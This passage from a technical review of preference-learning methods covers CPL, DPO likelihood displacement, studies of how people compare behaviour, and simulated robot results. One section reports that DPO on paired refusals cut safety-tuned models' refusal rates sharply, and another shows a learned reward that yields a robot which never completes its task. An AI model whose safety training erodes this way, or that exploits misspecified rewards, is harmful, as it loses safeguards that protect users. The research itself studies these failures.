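The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two gradients overlap. It is positive when raising one segment's probability also raises the other's. Both probabilities fall when the overlap is larger than |g⁺|² but smaller than |g⁻|². This happens in the two-move example, where the overlap is 1.44, |g⁺|² is 1.04 and |g⁻|² is 3.84.

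A neural network uses the same parameters for every state and action, so overlap arises even between single actions. For example, a model with one adjustable number θ might answer a question with "Yes", "No" or "Never", in proportions 0.2e^θ, 0.7e^(−θ) and 0.1e^(−2θ). Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" raises θ, because only a higher θ increases the ratio of "No" to "Never".

| θ | Yes | No | Never | No divided by Never |
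|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 52 |

The loss improves at every step, and the model ends up giving the opposite answer.

Real networks have billions of parameters, so whether their gradients overlap this much has to be measured. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using the test set of UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs. For 81.7% it was smaller than |g⁻|², so a step on the pair alone would make the dispreferred answer less likely. The step would make the preferred answer less likely too only if the overlap exceeded |g⁺|², so a positive overlap is not enough. Preferred and dispreferred answers in this dataset can be very similar, and in one pair both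 were the single word "Female".

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on a preferred answer also made answers with a similar meaning more probable. With many pairs, the update for one pair also affects related answers elsewhere in the dataset, and these updates can conflict. The paper suggests this as one possible reason why preferred answers become less probable.

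The logarithm creates another asymmetry between raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the dispreferred one's. If both start at 0.10, adding 0.05 to the preferred response widens the log-probability gap by 0.41, while subtracting 0.05 from the dispreferred one widens it by 0.69. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this gives the dispreferred response a disproportionate effect on training. If the combined probability of the two responses falls, the probability of responses outside the dataset must rise.

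### Many policies with the same loss

With limited data, the loss may not determine how much total probability the compared actions should have. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions. The dataset compares only the first two, and raters prefer each equally often. The loss is lowest whenever these two actions have equal probability, so the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.69, even though the second chooses the third action 80% of the time.

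The same thing happens in larger problems, which usually have far more log-probabilities, one for each combination of state and action, than comparisons. Any change to these log-probabilities that preserves the margin of every pair also preserves the loss. If the change makes the probabilities in some state sum to more or less than 1, adjusting the probability of an action missing from the data can often bring the sum back to 1. This is a practical danger for a robot, because an untried action can lead to a state that no recording covers.

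Continuous actions make the problem worse. In their main robot experiments, Hejna and colleagues used bell-curve policies of fixed width and took the log-probability of an action to be minus its squared distance from the centre. Suppose a rater prefers an action of 0.2 to an action of 0.5 in the same state. If c is the centre of the curve, the margin is

α [ (c − 0.5)² − (c − 0.2)² ] = α (0.21 − 0.6c)

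The gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred actions grows without limit as the policy's centre, c, decreases. Training on this pair alone therefore moves the centre past the preferred action and then away from both actions. Other comparisons may pull it back if the dataset contains them.

DPO's reference policy does not stop the bell curve from drifting away, because subtracting fixed reference scores only adds a constant to each margin. In the three-action example, a reference policy of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) leaves the two solutions tied at 0.69.

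Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not help. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a weaker objective that penalises departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. With rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for the three actions, β = 1 and the same reference policy, the full KL penalty gives an optimal policy of (0.54, 0.20, 0.27). If the penalty ignores the third action, the optimum is (0.15, 0.05, 0.80). Both policies make the first action e times as probable as the second, so the DPO loss is the same for both.

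More generally, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the weaker objective reduces the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference value. This condition nearly always holds when the dataset has only two responses per prompt. The proof shows that DPO allows such policies, but not that training will produce them.

### Weighting the dispreferred segment less

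Hejna and colleagues resolve the tie by multiplying the dispreferred segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1, the correction they adapted from An and colleagues. The loss becomes

−log σ(S⁺ − λS⁻)

Suppose α = 1 and the policy assigns log-probabilities of −2 and −3 to the preferred and dispreferred segments in one pair, and −12 and −13 to those in another. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for both pairs, since each margin is 1. With λ = 0.5, the quantities inside σ are −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and −12 + 6.5 = −5.5, so the losses are 0.97 and 5.50. Raising both log-probabilities in a pair by the same amount therefore lowers the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

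The factor λ also reduces the effect of overlapping gradients, because the preferred log-probability changes in proportion to |g⁺|² − λ g⁺·g⁻. In the two-move example, this quantity is −0.40 without the factor. With λ = 0.5 it is +0.32, so the preferred clip becomes more probable. With λ = 0.75 it is still negative, at −0.04. Hejna and colleagues used 0.5 for ordinary CPL and 0.75 for the version with a reference policy.

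For the bell curve, λ = 0.5 stops the drift at a centre of −0.1. This is an odd result, because the preferred action lies halfway between that centre and the dispreferred action. The correction also distorts the preferences that CPL recovers. If 75% of raters prefer one of two actions and α = 1, the ordinary loss gives that action a probability of 0.75, while λ = 0.5 gives it about 0.77. The convergence theorem for CPL therefore no longer applies exactly.

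Yang and colleagues apply the same kind of factor to DPO's dispreferred log-ratio. They prove that after one step, the gain in the preferred log-probability over ordinary DPO is proportional to the product of one minus the factor and the average weighted overlap between the gradients. A smaller factor gives a larger gain but usually makes the model worse at ranking pairs. They recommend a value close to 1, well above the 0.5 that worked for robots.

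The correction may be unnecessary when the policy collects new data during training. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) used λ when training robot policies on fixed datasets, but dropped it when the policy collected new attempts during training. They reasoned that raters would then see and judge any unfamiliar actions. This argument is plausible, but they give no comparison of online training with and without λ.

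### Adding imitation

The other common remedy adds an imitation term, such as −w log π(preferred segment), to the loss. CPO does this for translations. For robots, Hejna and colleagues tried a version that imitates all the recorded actions, preferred or not. They derived it from a limit on how far the policy may depart from the one that produced the data.

An imitation term acts directly on the probability of the preferred behaviour, which the margin does not determine. In the two-move example, with α = 1, a weight w above 0.13 makes the preferred clip more probable. As the policy learns to rank a pair correctly, the contrastive part of the gradient fades but the imitation part continues, so the policy may spend much of its training copying examples that are better than their alternatives but not necessarily good. If raters are unanimous, the margin can still grow without limit, since a preferred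 response with probability close to 1 satisfies both terms.

The table shows each loss applied to the earlier examples, with α = β = 1. The last column shows which way a small step moves the preferred clip in the two-move example.

| Loss | Loss at (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Loss at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CPL | 0.69 | 0.69 | less probable |
| With a reference policy | 0.69 | 0.69 | less probable |
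| With λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.43 | more probable |
| With imitation, w = 1 | 1.39 | 3.00 | more probable |

A reference policy still limits the effect of length and sets the ratio that training aims for, but it does not stop probability from shifting away from the responses in the dataset. The KL penalty in two-stage training is better at preventing this shift because it also applies to unfamiliar responses that the policy begins to produce.

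Both λ and imitation push the probability of the unjudged action towards zero, although the data contain no evidence that it is bad. Avoiding such actions is a reasonable precaution for a robot learning from fixed recordings, but less so for a language model, because nearly every good answer to a prompt is missing from the dataset.

### Falling probabilities in language models

Practitioners noticed early on that DPO often made preferred responses less probable. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tracked this in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Reddit summaries. When they fine-tuned the model by imitation before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and dispreferred summaries fell, although the gap between them grew. Without this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. They saw a similar contrast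 for CPL on a simulated robot bin-picking task, where implicit rewards fell during CPL if the model had first been trained by imitation and rose otherwise.

They argue that the fall is to be expected. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, the implicit reward is

average of β log (π / π_ref) = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average implicit reward of the reference policy's own samples is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. If the reference policy has learned to imitate the preferred responses, those responses resemble its samples, so their average implicit reward should fall too.

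The identity is correct, but the argument based on it covers preferred responses only to the extent that the reference policy reproduces their distribution. In the one-move gripper task, for example, the best policy has log-ratios of 0.477 for moving forward and −0.523 for each other move. Their average under the reference policy is −0.12, as the identity requires, yet the preferred move has become more probable. The argument also applies to any change in the policy, good or bad, so it doesn't show whether a fall is healthy or harmful.

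Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and examined where the lost probability goes. They began with a simple case in which each prompt contained a statement and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one round of imitation on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

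| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of the largest falls in the preferred token's probability were harmless. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability from "Yes" to "yes" and to versions of the word with a leading space. But when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, the opposite answer often became more likely. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", and training Llama to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never". Similar falls occurred in models trained without the imitation stage and in models trained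 with IPO, so neither imitation nor DPO's logistic loss is necessary for displacement.

Their explanation is based on how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this list with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. Tokens whose vectors point that way gain the most. If the vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards "Yes". The earlier model with a single parameter works the same way.

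For longer responses, they propose a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

This has the same form as the condition for the preferred log-probability to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. The theory relies on the strong simplification that training can adjust every hidden embedding independently, but the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a cause, did not predict displacement.

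A second experiment showed that displacement can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two answers to each request. When only one answer was a refusal, they labelled it as preferred. For more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training with DPO then lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

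Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term did. Discarding 95% of a dataset is drastic, however, and refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs. The experiment is close to a worst case, since most of its pairs contrasted two answers of the same type. Razin and colleagues note that DPO generally improves how well models follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

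### Later disputes over cause and harm

Similarity between responses remains a common explanation for displacement, but Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that no existing account covers methods both with and without a reference policy. They blame a lack of normalisation. The term for the sum over all responses cancels from the loss, so nothing in training preserves normalisation. In effect, this is the problem that Hejna and colleagues described for CPL, where the loss does not determine how much total probability the compared responses should have. The word "normalisation" can be confusing here, because a language model's probabilities always sum to 1. The two explanations are compatible, because the loss permits displacement and the overlap between the responses' gradients influences whether it happens.

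The proposed remedy, N-DPO, penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses, after adjusting for length. In the three-action example, with a reference policy of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), N-DPO favours that same policy, so the unjudged action keeps its original probability. This is a more natural choice for language models than reducing that probability to zero.

Im and colleagues also suggest why models can improve while their preferred responses become less probable. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop for a single token in a response was typically about 10. One such drop makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable, even if the probabilities of the other tokens stay about the same. A large fall in a response's total log-probability may therefore come from very few tokens.

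They trained three models on UltraFeedback with several remedies. One of these, DPOP, adds a penalty when the model gives a preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. The table shows each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following. The figure in brackets is the change in the model's average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

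| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |
| DPO with imitation | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPOP | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |

Ordinary DPO produced better answers than either remedy that directly keeps the preferred response's probability from falling, so preventing displacement is evidently not always worthwhile. Llama's win rate fell from 18.8 to 4.1 with imitation, but this may reflect poor examples or poor tuning, so it is weak evidence against imitation in general. N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models.

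Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with one that no longer favours lowering the probability of every response in the dataset. In their method, SquaredPO, the score of a response is β (log t)/t, where t is its probability divided by its reference probability. If the preferred response falls to half its reference probability, its log-ratio counts twice as much, which discourages a further fall. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive results on a Llama model trained on the Reddit summaries. However, the score peaks when t is about 2.7, so making a preferred response more probable beyond that point lowers its score.

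Researchers also disagree about whether to discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps them and changes how the model trains on them. Its method, MixDPO, outperformed both DPOP and DPO with an imitation term when used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. This supports using difficult pairs, but it does not show that keeping them would be safe in the refusal experiment.

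The harm probably depends on how many good responses a prompt has. A request for advice has many acceptable answers, so probability taken from one may well go to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a mathematics problem has only a few correct responses, and several studies have found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

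## Studies of how people compare behaviour

CPL's guarantee holds only if people judge segments by regret. The main evidence that they do comes from Knox and colleagues, who asked people to compare short drives in a simple computer game. The evidence is not fully independent, since Knox and Scott Niekum, who both worked on the study, later co-wrote the CPL paper.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues designed a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the score on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin in a cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the drive. Nothing in the game is random. They made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to work out, which makes the test harder for a model that assumes people recognise optimal behaviour.

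Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants learned the rules and rewards by driving the van themselves, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long. For each pair, they could pick a clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The game allows nearly 30 million such pairs, and the researchers chose many for which the two models make different predictions. They then discarded the data of 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the game and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 judgements.

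### How well each model predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues gave each model the true rewards, fitted one parameter for how consistent people's choices were, and tested the predictions on held-out judgements. The last column converts the average loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the choices people made.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
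| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The loss could not reach zero, because an answer of "same" counts as half a choice each way. However, the model with three fitted weights predicted the choices better, so some of the loss was avoidable. It scores a clip by a weighted sum of the value of its starting state, its partial return and the value of its final state. Regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return to 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94.

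People gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half weight to where it started. If two vans both drive perfectly along ordinary road but one starts ten moves closer to the destination, regret is zero for both, so the regret model predicts an even split. The fitted weights predict that 80% of people pick the van that started closer. Under CPL, that preference would count as evidence that the closer van's moves were better. This is relevant to CPL's robot experiments because most of the pairs in them start in different states.

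Final states clearly influenced people's choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any of the models.

### Policies learned from the choices

Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn a reward function from the choices, then computed the best policy for that reward. With all the data, both models led to near-optimal driving. When they split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 judgements, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

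The largest difference came from an early version of the dataset, with 1,437 judgements. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model −12.7. The gap came from the choice of pairs rather than from how people judge.

In that version, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the drive ended, so adding a constant to the reward for every move did not change the partial-return model's predictions. To fix this, Knox and colleagues collected a second round of data that included pairs in which one drive ended early. Removing only those pairs brought the score back to −12.7.

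Models that predicted people's choices better did not always produce better driving. Neither the model with three fitted weights nor a model that ignores the starting state ever led to better policies than regret did. None of these comparisons tested CPL, which also assumes a bonus for randomness that the study's version of regret leaves out.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most systems that learn from preferences assume that people judge behaviour by partial return, and many of them work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines why they would work if people judge by regret instead. All its preferences are artificial, generated from the regret model, so it explores what follows if people judge by regret but does not test whether they do.

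As the derivation of CPL showed, such a method treats approximate optimal advantages as rewards. This does no harm if the advantages are exact. It can even help, because the action with the highest immediate reward is then always the best one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. In 100 simulated grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true rewards.

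Using learned advantages as rewards can produce bad behaviour when the advantages contain errors. In the gripper task, staying put one step from the handle has an advantage of −0.1, and moving forward has 0. Suppose the learned values are all too high by 0.2, an error that comparisons between equally long segments cannot reveal. Moving forward then gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the attempt, while staying put gives 0.1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, staying put forever has a discounted return of 1, so reinforcement learning produces a gripper that never touches the handle. A policy that takes the action with the highest learned advantage still moves forward.

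The paper compared these two ways of using the learned advantages in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. They performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better approach depended, as predicted, on whether the agent could collect positive reward by moving in a loop and whether the best policy finishes the task. Adding segments that continue after the task ends, with a reward of zero, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

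The same reasoning suggests a different interpretation of how companies train chatbots. Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time and ignores the rest of the conversation, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training code would be the same either way. This interpretation requires raters to anticipate how a conversation will go, but the paper has no human data on whether they do.

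### Changing how people judge

Instead of fitting the model to people, researchers can try to fit people to the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which path scored higher on it.
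- They changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

In another experiment, researchers trained people on the delivery game, then had them judge clips from an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each model, in control groups and in groups the researchers had steered towards that model.

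| Method | Partial return, control | Partial return, steered | Regret, control | Regret, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked for both models, but it requires knowing the true rewards, and anyone who knows those has little reason to collect preferences. Training also worked for both models within the same game, but only training in partial return carried over to the new game, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate. People trained in regret rated their ability to work it out at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return. However, they agreed more with the rule they had learned, at 6.6 compared with 4.8. Changing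 the question moved people towards partial return but not detectably towards regret.

Apart from the experiment with displayed numbers, each group had only nine or ten people. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 9 of the 19 people in the control group but only 1 of the 11 in the group trained in regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

The control groups' choices fit regret better than partial return in all four experiments. The control group for displayed numbers probably adds little new evidence, because it seems to consist largely of the participants from the 2022 study. Everyone in the displayed-numbers experiment also saw regret during practice, under the name "opportunity cost". If the 2022 participants saw it too, the display may have made them more likely to judge by regret.

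The other three control groups don't have this weakness, because they were new participants who saw only the van's score during practice. Their choices still agreed with regret 13 to 15 percentage points more often than with partial return. Some of that gap may come from ties, since short clips often have equal partial returns. The clips in each pair also started from the same cell, so the starting value cancelled out. The results therefore support the idea that people look ahead from the end of a clip, but they can't show whether people allow for where it began.

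Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, to separate good decisions from good luck. They tried two questions, each meant to move people's choices towards a particular model, but with ten people per group neither did so significantly. A question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes moved choices towards the regret model instead. Whether people ignore luck, as CPL requires, is still largely unknown.

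### What people believe about the agent

Regret compares behaviour with the best possible policy, but a rater may have a less capable agent in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. They propose replacing the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the rater expects the agent to follow. In their human study, simple prompts about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences.

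Evidence that raters' beliefs about the agent affect their comparisons challenges the regret model, because the optimal advantage of an action doesn't depend on those beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters usually give the most useful labels when they have realistic beliefs about what the agent can learn. In their simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies. That assumption would be right if comparisons were unlimited and noiseless and the policy could represent any behaviour.

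People's preferences can also reflect false beliefs about the world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a clip in which it heads left, away from the treasure. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are correct then infers that something valuable is on the left, and CPL would make moving left more probable.

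Marklund and Van Roy's alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the person's own estimate of future reward to the partial return. Their method learns that estimate separately from the reward, so a mistaken belief need not distort the inferred goal. They support it with theory and simulation but no new human data. If the person's estimates are correct, their model corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 1 in the delivery game. The fitted starting weight of −0.53 is about halfway between this model's 0 and regret's −1.

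There is less evidence from more realistic tasks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots and could see each clip's total reward. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This counts against partial return, but the study did not compare it with regret.

### Judgements of text

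No known experiment tests whether regret or partial return better explains people's judgements of text. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that regret is the more natural interpretation of such feedback, but this argument can't replace a test. Ordinary preference data can't distinguish the two models because it compares complete answers to the same prompt, where both predict the same choices. A test would need unfinished answers or conversations that stop midway. It would also need a known reward, which the delivery game has but most writing doesn't.

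Work on text raises a more basic doubt about whether the labels express stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings and found that people's inconsistencies tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. CPL treats the rate of disagreement as a measure of how much better one segment is than another. If some of that disagreement comes from people who have no settled opinion, or who understand the question differently, CPL will wrongly treat it as information about the behaviour, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct the error.

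## Experiments with simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL mainly on a simulated robot arm, using preference labels they computed from the regret model. The experiments therefore show how well CPL learns when its assumption about raters roughly holds, but not whether that assumption is true of people.

The six tasks come from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which the robot arm performs tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 attempts with random noise added to the actions. The success rates of these attempts ranged from 16% on Button Press to 60% on Drawer Open. The researchers then cut segments of 64 moves at random from the recordings.

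To label the segments, the researchers trained an expert policy to 100% success with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm that also estimates action values. They included the recorded attempts in the expert's training data so that its estimates would also be accurate for mediocre behaviour. They used the telescoping identity to score each segment from its rewards and the values of its first and last states.

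In practice, the computed labels matched CPL's assumption only loosely. Hejna and colleagues compared four ways of estimating advantages that should, in theory, all give the same answer. On the four tasks they show, any two methods agreed on between 44% and 74% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. One of the four was α log π*, which CPL assumes is equal to the advantage. It agreed with the method they chose for labeling on 61% to 74% of comparisons.

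The experiments used two kinds of dataset. The dense one compares each of 2,500 segments with every other, for about 3.1 million pairs. The sparse one has 20,000 segments but only 10,000 comparisons. A computer can easily produce the dense labels, but human raters would need about 25,000 comparisons to rank 2,500 segments, even if they never contradicted themselves. A complete ranking also contains no disagreement, but CPL's convergence theorem relies on noisy labels.

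### Success rates and cost

The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed datasets. P-IQL assumes that raters judge by partial return. This assumption is wrong when the labels are based on regret, but in theory the error does no harm. The table gives success rates in percent, with CPL before the slash and P-IQL after it.

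| Task | Recorded attempts | Coordinates, dense | Coordinates, sparse | Images, dense | Images, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 80.0 / 70.6 | 83.2 / 75.0 | 80.0 / 83.7 | 78.5 / 80.0 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 24.5 / 16.2 | 29.8 / 19.5 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 31.3 / 27.2 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 80.0 / 69.0 | 77.9 / 79.0 | 73.6 / 68.0 | 70.2 / 74.8 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 83.6 / 71.1 | 79.1 / 76.2 | 80.3 / 76.0 | 79.5 / 80.3 |
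| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 61.1 / 49.6 | 56.4 / 55.5 | 57.3 / 51.2 | 61.0 / 54.8 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 70.4 / 60.6 | 81.2 / 73.4 | 68.3 / 67.7 | 72.0 / 72.5 |
| Average | 43.6 | 66.6 / 56.2 | 67.9 / 63.1 | 64.5 / 61.5 | 65.4 / 64.9 |

CPL did clearly better when the policy received the coordinates of the arm and objects. With camera images, its average lead fell to 3 points on dense data and almost zero on sparse data. This slightly weakens the argument that CPL is most useful where reinforcement learning struggles, since images were expected to be the hard case. Hejna and colleagues suggest that randomly shifting the images during training, which they could not do with coordinates, improved P-IQL's value estimates.

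CPL also did more than copy good behaviour. Imitating all the segments first and then only the preferred ones gave average success rates of 51% to 54%. Imitating the best 5% or 10% of attempts, chosen by their true reward, gave about 48%. PPO averaged about 60%, but it collected 3.84 million extra moves from the simulator. Hejna and colleagues found PPO very sensitive to the strength of its KL penalty, so better tuning might have raised its average.

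Each of these numbers is the highest point of a curve that Hejna and colleagues made by averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints and several training runs. They reported the peak because supervised methods such as CPL overfit easily, while reinforcement learning takes longer to converge. Reporting the peak assumes that an engineer can test the robot during training and stop at the right moment, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a real robot.

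CPL needed considerably less computation than P-IQL. For images, it trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 9.6 million in 16.5 hours for P-IQL. P-IQL has more parameters because it needs a reward model and two value networks as well as a policy. However, CPL's loss covers whole segments, so long ones take up a lot of memory.

CPL also benefited more than P-IQL from extra comparisons. With 5,000 segments, raising the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16 improved CPL on every task except Plate Slide, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. P-IQL's reward model had begun to underfit. On Door Open, its loss ended near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and near 0.16 with 16. Hejna and colleagues had tuned every method for 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings for larger numbers, so some of P-IQL's trouble may be due to tuning.

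### A test with human preferences

Hejna and colleagues also tested contrastive preference learning on human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour. They compared it with P-IQL and Preference Transformer, a two-stage method with a more elaborate reward model. The "medium-expert" recordings mix mediocre and expert behaviour, while the "medium-replay" recordings show a policy that was still learning. Scores are scaled so that an expert gets roughly 100.

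| Recordings | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won easily on one dataset and lost badly on another. It could not learn well from so few comparisons alone, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two segments the human would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. This is not a reward model in the usual sense, because it scores whole segments rather than single moves, but the method no longer consists only of fitting a policy to human choices.

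They suggest that CPL did poorly on Walker because the labels may not follow the regret model. The dataset's creators told them that a single user had labelled it using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The two replay datasets also contain behaviour from many versions of a policy, and CPL trailed Preference Transformer on both. Cho and colleagues argue that such mixtures are a general problem for CPL.

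### Regret and the policy behind the recordings

Cho and colleagues object that CPL ignores which policy produced the recorded behaviour. Suppose the gripper is one step from the handle and moves back. If it then moves forward until it reaches the handle, moving back has a value of 0.81, a loss of 0.19 compared with the best action. If the policy that made the recording would instead have stayed put forever, moving back has a value of 0 and the loss is 1. CPL uses a loss of 0.19 in both cases, because optimal advantage assumes perfect behaviour after the action.

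They define regret with the behaviour policy π_b, the policy that produced the segment. The score of a move becomes

Q^π_b(s, a) − V*(s)

instead of Q*(s, a) − V*(s). Knox and colleagues, and CPL after them, use "regret" for the version with Q*, so the same word covers two different quantities.

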